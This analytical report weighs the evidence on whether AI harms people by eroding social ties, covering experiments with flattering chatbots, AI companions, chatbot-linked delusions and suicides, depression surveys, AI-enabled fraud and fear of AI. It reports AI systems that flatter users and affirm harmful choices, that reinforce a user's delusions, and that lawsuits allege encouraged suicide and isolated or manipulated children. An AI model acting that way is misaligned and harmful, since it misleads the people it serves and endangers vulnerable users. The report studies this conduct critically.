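In the main experiment, 1,364 American adults spent three weeks in one of four groups. In three groups, participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with an AI that, depending on the group, affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The fourth group used no assigned AI. The researchers chose topics on which approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

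People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. That gap is about what would result if one person in five lowered their answer by one point. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the flattering AI seems to have affected how satisfied people were with their social interactions before it affected how much they socialized.

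Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering AI did so by raising people's standards. With the neutral AI, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the AI. With the flattering AI, the gap was only 0.13 points, although people did not clearly feel less understood by those around them. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI led participants to expect that being understood by a friend, relative or partner would take more effort. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further.

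If that feeling lasts, it could displace human contact. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether she was right to snap at her mother. It tells her that her reaction was completely understandable, so she doesn't ring her sister about it. The sister might have agreed, or might have reminded her that their mother had just come out of hospital. One missed call makes little difference, but if it happens every week, the sisters may stop discussing such things. The three-week experiment did not find less contact, so this remains a prediction.

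The results also show that the claim about ties depends heavily on how researchers measure them. Changes in ties would appear to explain much of the harm if researchers asked how satisfying people's relationships were, but none of it if they counted hours spent with others. A friendship can become less valuable to both people even if they meet as often as before.

The finding is tentative because satisfaction with social life was an exploratory outcome. The flattering AI had no clear effect on two main outcomes, how understood people felt by others and how intellectually humble they were, and it did not affect their emotional wellbeing. The comparison with a neutral AI measures the effect of flattery, not the effect of starting to confide in AI after confiding only in friends. The group without AI can't be used to measure that second effect because its members did not complete the weekly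 surveys about their social lives.

Letting people choose between flattering and neutral AI may not protect them, because many prefer flattery. When 500 people each tried three styles of AI without labels, 55 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, rather than that it gave better advice. Kirk and colleagues found a similar problem with warmth. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers in short conversations, which is when a warm AI has its greatest advantage.

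### Could companions help the most isolated?

The case for AI companions is strongest for people who have little human contact to displace. An 85-year-old widow who can't leave her flat and hears from her son once a month isn't giving up time with friends when she talks to a chatbot. If it makes an hour of her afternoon less lonely, that is a real benefit even if the effect has gone by evening, just as a four-hour painkiller is a real benefit to someone in constant pain.

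Companions are also available when other people aren't. Interviewees in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* repeatedly said that they talked to chatbots when they were alone, often late at night or when they couldn't sleep. Few people have a friend they can call at that hour. Some interviewees also saw the chatbot as a refuge from other people's demands, so talking to it may sometimes have replaced time they would have chosen to spend alone.

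Some direct evidence suggests that AI companions relieve loneliness. Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A fall over time is weak evidence, however, because loneliness also fell among De Freitas's participants who only answered questions. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which summarises a talk on the research by De Freitas and colleagues, reports that companions helped lonelier people more, though only temporarily. Lonelier people also have more room to improve, and people who are at their loneliest on the first day tend to feel somewhat better later whatever they do.

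Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the study of first-year students, told UBC that students have many chances to meet people, so companions could still be valuable to more isolated people such as the elderly. Her experiment can't rule this out, because its participants were surrounded by potential friends. A chatbot that is a poor substitute for people on a campus might be much better than no company for someone who is isolated.

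Evidence from younger users suggests the opposite. In the earlier Character.AI survey, intensive use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few friends and family, the group companions ought to help most, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. But participants were surveyed only once, and depression may lead people both to lose friends and to use chatbots heavily. In the experiments on flattering AI, effects on the main outcomes did not clearly differ between people with weaker social networks and others. It is therefore unclear whether strong social ties protect people from any harm companions may cause.

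Isolation is also sometimes temporary. De Freitas and colleagues note that loneliness pushes people to seek company, much as hunger pushes them to eat. A 24-year-old who has just moved to a new city may join a climbing club because his evenings are unbearable. If a companion makes them bearable, he might put off joining for a year. That would be a serious loss for him, while the widow would lose almost nothing because she can't join a club however lonely she feels. None of the experiments followed people long enough to find out whether relief delays friendship in this way.

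An AI companion could instead help people connect with others. For someone with severe social anxiety, practising a conversation with a chatbot may make it easier to speak to a neighbour. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing companions that join in conversations between partners, relatives or friends, or help them do things together. Developers would need to measure such a companion's success by something other than the time people spend with it, because it would sometimes succeed by persuading them to close the app and go out.

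For many isolated people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot might be a phone call from a volunteer. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which trained callers rang people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and reduced their loneliness over four weeks. A chatbot is cheaper and doesn't require volunteers, so it may be worth having where nobody is going to call. But if a charity or local council replaced its callers with chatbots to save money, some people could lose their only regular conversation with another person, even though they never chose a chatbot instead.

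## Which harms of AI do not depend on lost ties?

AI harms people mainly by dissolving their social ties only if its other harms add up to less. Some of those harms can affect people who still have all their friends and family. A chatbot may encourage a delusion, or a scammer may use a cloned voice to take a pensioner's savings. Lost jobs and wages also count, although few existing workers seem to have lost their jobs to AI by late 2026. Comparing these harms with lost ties requires knowing how many people each one affects, how badly, and whether people with weak ties suffer more from them.

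### Delusions and suicidal thinking

Some psychiatrists suspect that a chatbot can strengthen a delusion through a feedback loop. For example, a man writes that his neighbours are watching him. The chatbot tends to agree with its users, so it treats the idea as plausible and asks what he has noticed. He looks for more signs and reports them, and the next answer builds on those. A friend might have interrupted the loop by changing the subject or ringing his doctor.

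The clinical evidence that chatbots harm mental health comes mostly from individual cases. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence of harm as anecdotal, and the suggested link with suicide attempts as rare. Case reports can't show how often chatbots cause a crisis, because they have no comparison group. Mania can make people talk and write far more than usual, so a very long conversation with a chatbot may be an early symptom of the illness.

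The largest numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.07 per cent of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people, with some people in more than one group.

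These estimates are uncertain because the conversations are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide. A detection system finds 80 of them, misses the other 20, and wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else, which is about 70 people. It would report 150 people, or 0.15 per cent of users, and nearly half of those reports would be false alarms.

Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show how many ChatGPT had made worse. Some users may have got help because the chatbot gave them a helpline number. OpenAI reported that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent. The new model met the company's standards 91 per cent of the time on deliberately difficult test conversations, compared with 77 per cent for the previous model. But OpenAI set those standards itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed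 with each other on only 71 to 77 per cent of answers.

Lawsuits describe individual cases in more detail, but they contain allegations, not findings. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Eight states sued the company in October 2026, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they also accuse it of reinforcing delusions. OpenAI replied that it has added parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

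No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app company's website. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the two sides settled before trial. A trial would have decided who was responsible for his death, but the number of similar deaths would still be unknown.

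Some plaintiffs blame lost ties. Moen quotes a filing by several states that describes private suits as alleging that Character Technologies' chatbots isolated children as well as manipulating them. Other cases suggest that having a family doesn't reliably protect a child. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that a North Carolina couple sued Google after their 13-year-old daughter had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI. Her parents cared enough to go to court, but she might have told them sooner if she had had no chatbot to tell. In that case, the harm came partly from the chatbot replacing contact with her parents.

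Weak social ties probably raise the risk, as they seem to for deaths of despair, and an isolated user has fewer people to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI could help test this by publishing how many of the users who seem suicidal also seem to rely on ChatGPT at the expense of other people. It has said only that the two groups overlap.

### Does ordinary use cause depression?

Severe crises are rare, but even a slight effect on mood could matter if it reached everyone who uses AI. Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025, of whom about 10 per cent used AI at least daily. The survey measured depression with a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where a score of 10 or more usually means a person should see a doctor. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar traits, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people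 who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher.

Daily users also had 29 per cent higher odds of scoring 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate depression. About 26 per cent of other people scored that high, so the higher odds imply that about 31 per cent of daily users did. If AI caused the whole difference, it would account for that level of depression in about five in every 1,000 American adults, a much larger problem than the crises OpenAI counted. But Perlis and colleagues stress that depressed people may use AI more, or that something else may cause both the depression and the AI use.

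The survey provides little evidence about whether lost ties are involved. Personal use was associated with more symptoms and use for work or school was not, but "personal" could mean confiding in a chatbot or planning a holiday. AI use was also unrelated to social media use, but someone can scroll through social media as much as ever and still stop ringing her sister. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that helps journalists report science, therefore went too far in taking this finding as a sign that AI probably isn't displacing social activities.

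*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found that depressive symptoms were linked to what students used AI for, but not to how often they used it. Students who used it to search for information had fewer symptoms. Those who used it for company had more, but so did those who used it for writing or programming, and by slightly larger margins. If AI made students depressed mainly by replacing their friends, one would expect company to have the strongest link to symptoms.

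Perlis and his team then sought stronger evidence on whether AI use causes depressive symptoms. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), published in BMJ Mental Health, uses target trial emulation. In this method, researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could take part, what each group would do and when to measure the result. They then search existing data for people who happened to behave like each group. In this study, one group used AI at least several times a week and the other used it less or not at all, and the researchers compared their depression scores at a later survey.

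Nobody had assigned these people to groups at random, so the groups could differ from the start. Researchers deal with this by giving some people more weight than others. Suppose 40 of 100 frequent users were already depressed, compared with 20 of 100 other people. Depressed people score 12 and everyone else scores 4, however often they use AI. The frequent users then average 7.2 and the others 5.6, a gap of 1.6 points that AI did not cause. If each depressed person in the second group counts twice and everyone else in it counts as three-quarters of a person, that group also averages 7.2 and the gap disappears. This corrects only for differences that researchers have measured.

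In the emulated trial, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others at follow-up, with a margin of error from −0.94 to 0.59. Perlis and colleagues concluded that AI use is unlikely to increase depression in most American adults. They added that differences between users and non-users may explain the earlier findings (quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*).

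The second study followed people over time, so it is better evidence about cause, but still not strong evidence. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first round answered again, and people who had become seriously depressed may have been less likely to do so. Its surveys also ended in January 2025, before the larger survey, so they cover older models and a time when fewer people used AI heavily.

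The two results also conflict less than they appear to. In the larger survey, 54 per cent of people who used AI at least several times a week used it daily. If AI raised daily users' scores by one point and affected nobody else, the average score of all these frequent users would rise by 0.54 points. That is just inside the emulated trial's margin of error, so the trial makes a harm of this size less likely but does not rule it out.

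The second study also could not detect a disaster that happened to one user in 1,000. If frequent users were as likely as others to answer again, it followed about 470 of them, and probably none would have had such a disaster. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out large effects in a very small group.

### Measured benefits

Some AI programs relieve depression, which reduces AI's net harm. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools seven randomised trials with 533 participants. The programs reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations, so the average user had fewer symptoms than about 60 per cent of the comparison group. They had no clear effect on loneliness. On this evidence, AI can improve older people's mood without improving their relationships, and it might similarly worsen someone's mood without damaging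 their relationships.

Programs that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, have had mixed results. *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms* found that 4 of 16 programs reduced depressive symptoms when researchers counted everyone who started, including those who gave up. The number rose to 7 when the review also accepted analyses limited to people who finished or followed the program. The first 4 results are more reliable, but all of them came from software that follows fixed rules, so we can learn little from them about chatbots like ChatGPT.

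### Fraud and cyberattacks

Criminals use AI to write convincing messages, hold thousands of conversations at once and copy people's voices. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Older adults lost $352 million of this, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives totals of a million complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, so AI-related cases made up about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

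The true losses are probably higher than the FBI's figure, because many victims never complain and others don't realise that the scammer used AI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, the same ratio as for online crime in general, so the federation may have just scaled up the reported losses. Some victims, though, would have lost their money to an ordinary scammer even without AI.

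Losing one's savings can be devastating. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, most of whom had not known. It referred 38 of them, one in 100, to a specialist for suicide intervention. Not all of these scams involved AI, but investment fraud also accounts for about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses, at an average of roughly $145,000 per complaint.

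Weak ties make some scams easier and others harder. A lonely widower may send money to a fake woman whose messages come from a chatbot. If he had been in touch with his daughter, she might have warned him. But a scam that uses a grandson's cloned voice to beg for bail money works because his grandmother loves him, and it would fail on a woman with no grandchildren. Americans reported losing over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025, out of $19 million that the FBI attributes to AI-related romance and confidence scams. The FBI doesn't record how isolated complainants are, so its figures can't show whether isolated people lose more overall.

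Few complaints to the FBI in 2025 linked AI with attacks on computer systems. Those that did included 60 data breaches at organisations, 42 cases of malicious software and 16 of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Attacks have increased since. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month that spring. AI may have contributed to many of these breaches.

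Such counts are a poor guide to welfare, because a million people whose email addresses leak may hardly notice, while one patient whose operation is cancelled could die. Friends can help with the consequences, for instance by driving the patient to another hospital, but the attack can do harm even when no one is lonely.

### Is fear of AI a harm?

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). If this concern makes all of them worse off, fear may be the most widespread harm AI has done so far.

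But stated concern isn't necessarily distress. One person who tells a pollster she is very concerned may not think about AI again for a month, while another who gives the same answer may lie awake wondering whether his children will grow up. The same poll result could therefore accompany very different losses of life satisfaction. If each of the 73 concerned people in every 100 lost 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the average across all 100 would fall by 0.073 points. If one of them lost half a point and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by 0.005.

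To measure the harm from worrying about AI, researchers could ask people how often they thought about it the day before and whether it kept them awake. Following the same people before and after a widely reported warning would be better. Worry may also help by leading people to demand precautions. If the danger is real, the deaths it could cause would matter far more than the worry.

Social ties could increase or reduce this fear. A father may worry more because he has children, but he may also have a wife who can calm him down.

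### Which harms would remain?

Weak ties can make a harm worse even if AI did not weaken them. For example, the widower in the romance scam may have been lonely since his wife died in 2010. The table therefore separates harms that weak ties make worse from harms that AI causes by weakening ties. The answers in the table are judgements, because the sources contain almost nothing about people's relationships.

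| Harm | Worse for people with weak ties? | Would it remain if AI weakened no ties? |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged delusions and suicidal thinking | Probably | Partly, but less if people still confided in family |
| Depression from ordinary use, if it occurs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Romance scams | Probably | Yes |
| Scams using a relative's cloned voice | Probably not | Yes |
| Investment fraud | Perhaps, if nobody is there to warn them | Yes |
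| Cyberattacks | A little | Yes |
| Fear of AI | Unclear | Yes |

Most of these harms would therefore remain even if people kept their social ties. The main exception is crises in which a chatbot replaced a conversation with someone who could have helped. Some direct harms also damage ties later. Suicide does, and a man who has lost his family's savings may also lose his marriage. Classifying harms only by how they began would miss this later damage.

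### Comparing a few deaths with many small losses

Even with perfect figures for every harm, ranking them would require deciding what to add up. Suppose that in a city of a million people, chatbots cause ten suicides. Each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years with a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10. AI also makes 100,000 people slightly lonelier, which lowers their satisfaction by 0.1 points for three months.

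One way to compare these losses is to multiply points of satisfaction by years and by people. The loss from loneliness comes to 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2,500 point-years, and the loss from the suicides is larger, at 10 × 40 × 7 = 2,800. But this assumes that a life at 0 out of 10 is no better or worse than being dead. If that neutral point is 2 out of 10, each year lost counts for only 5 points. The same suicides then come to 2,000 point-years, and loneliness becomes the larger harm.

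Other reasonable measures give different answers. A health ministry that counts only deaths would ignore the loneliness. Someone who thinks severe suffering matters more than the same total spread across many people might give the suicides several times as much weight. Someone else might think nobody notices a change of 0.1 points and leave it out.

The choice of measure also affects how benefits count. If an AI program raised the satisfaction of 10,000 older people by 0.25 points for a year, it would add 2,500 point-years, exactly offsetting the loss from loneliness. The two together would then amount to no net harm if we simply add up gains and losses, but if we give priority to the worst-off, the program would do little to make up for the ten deaths.
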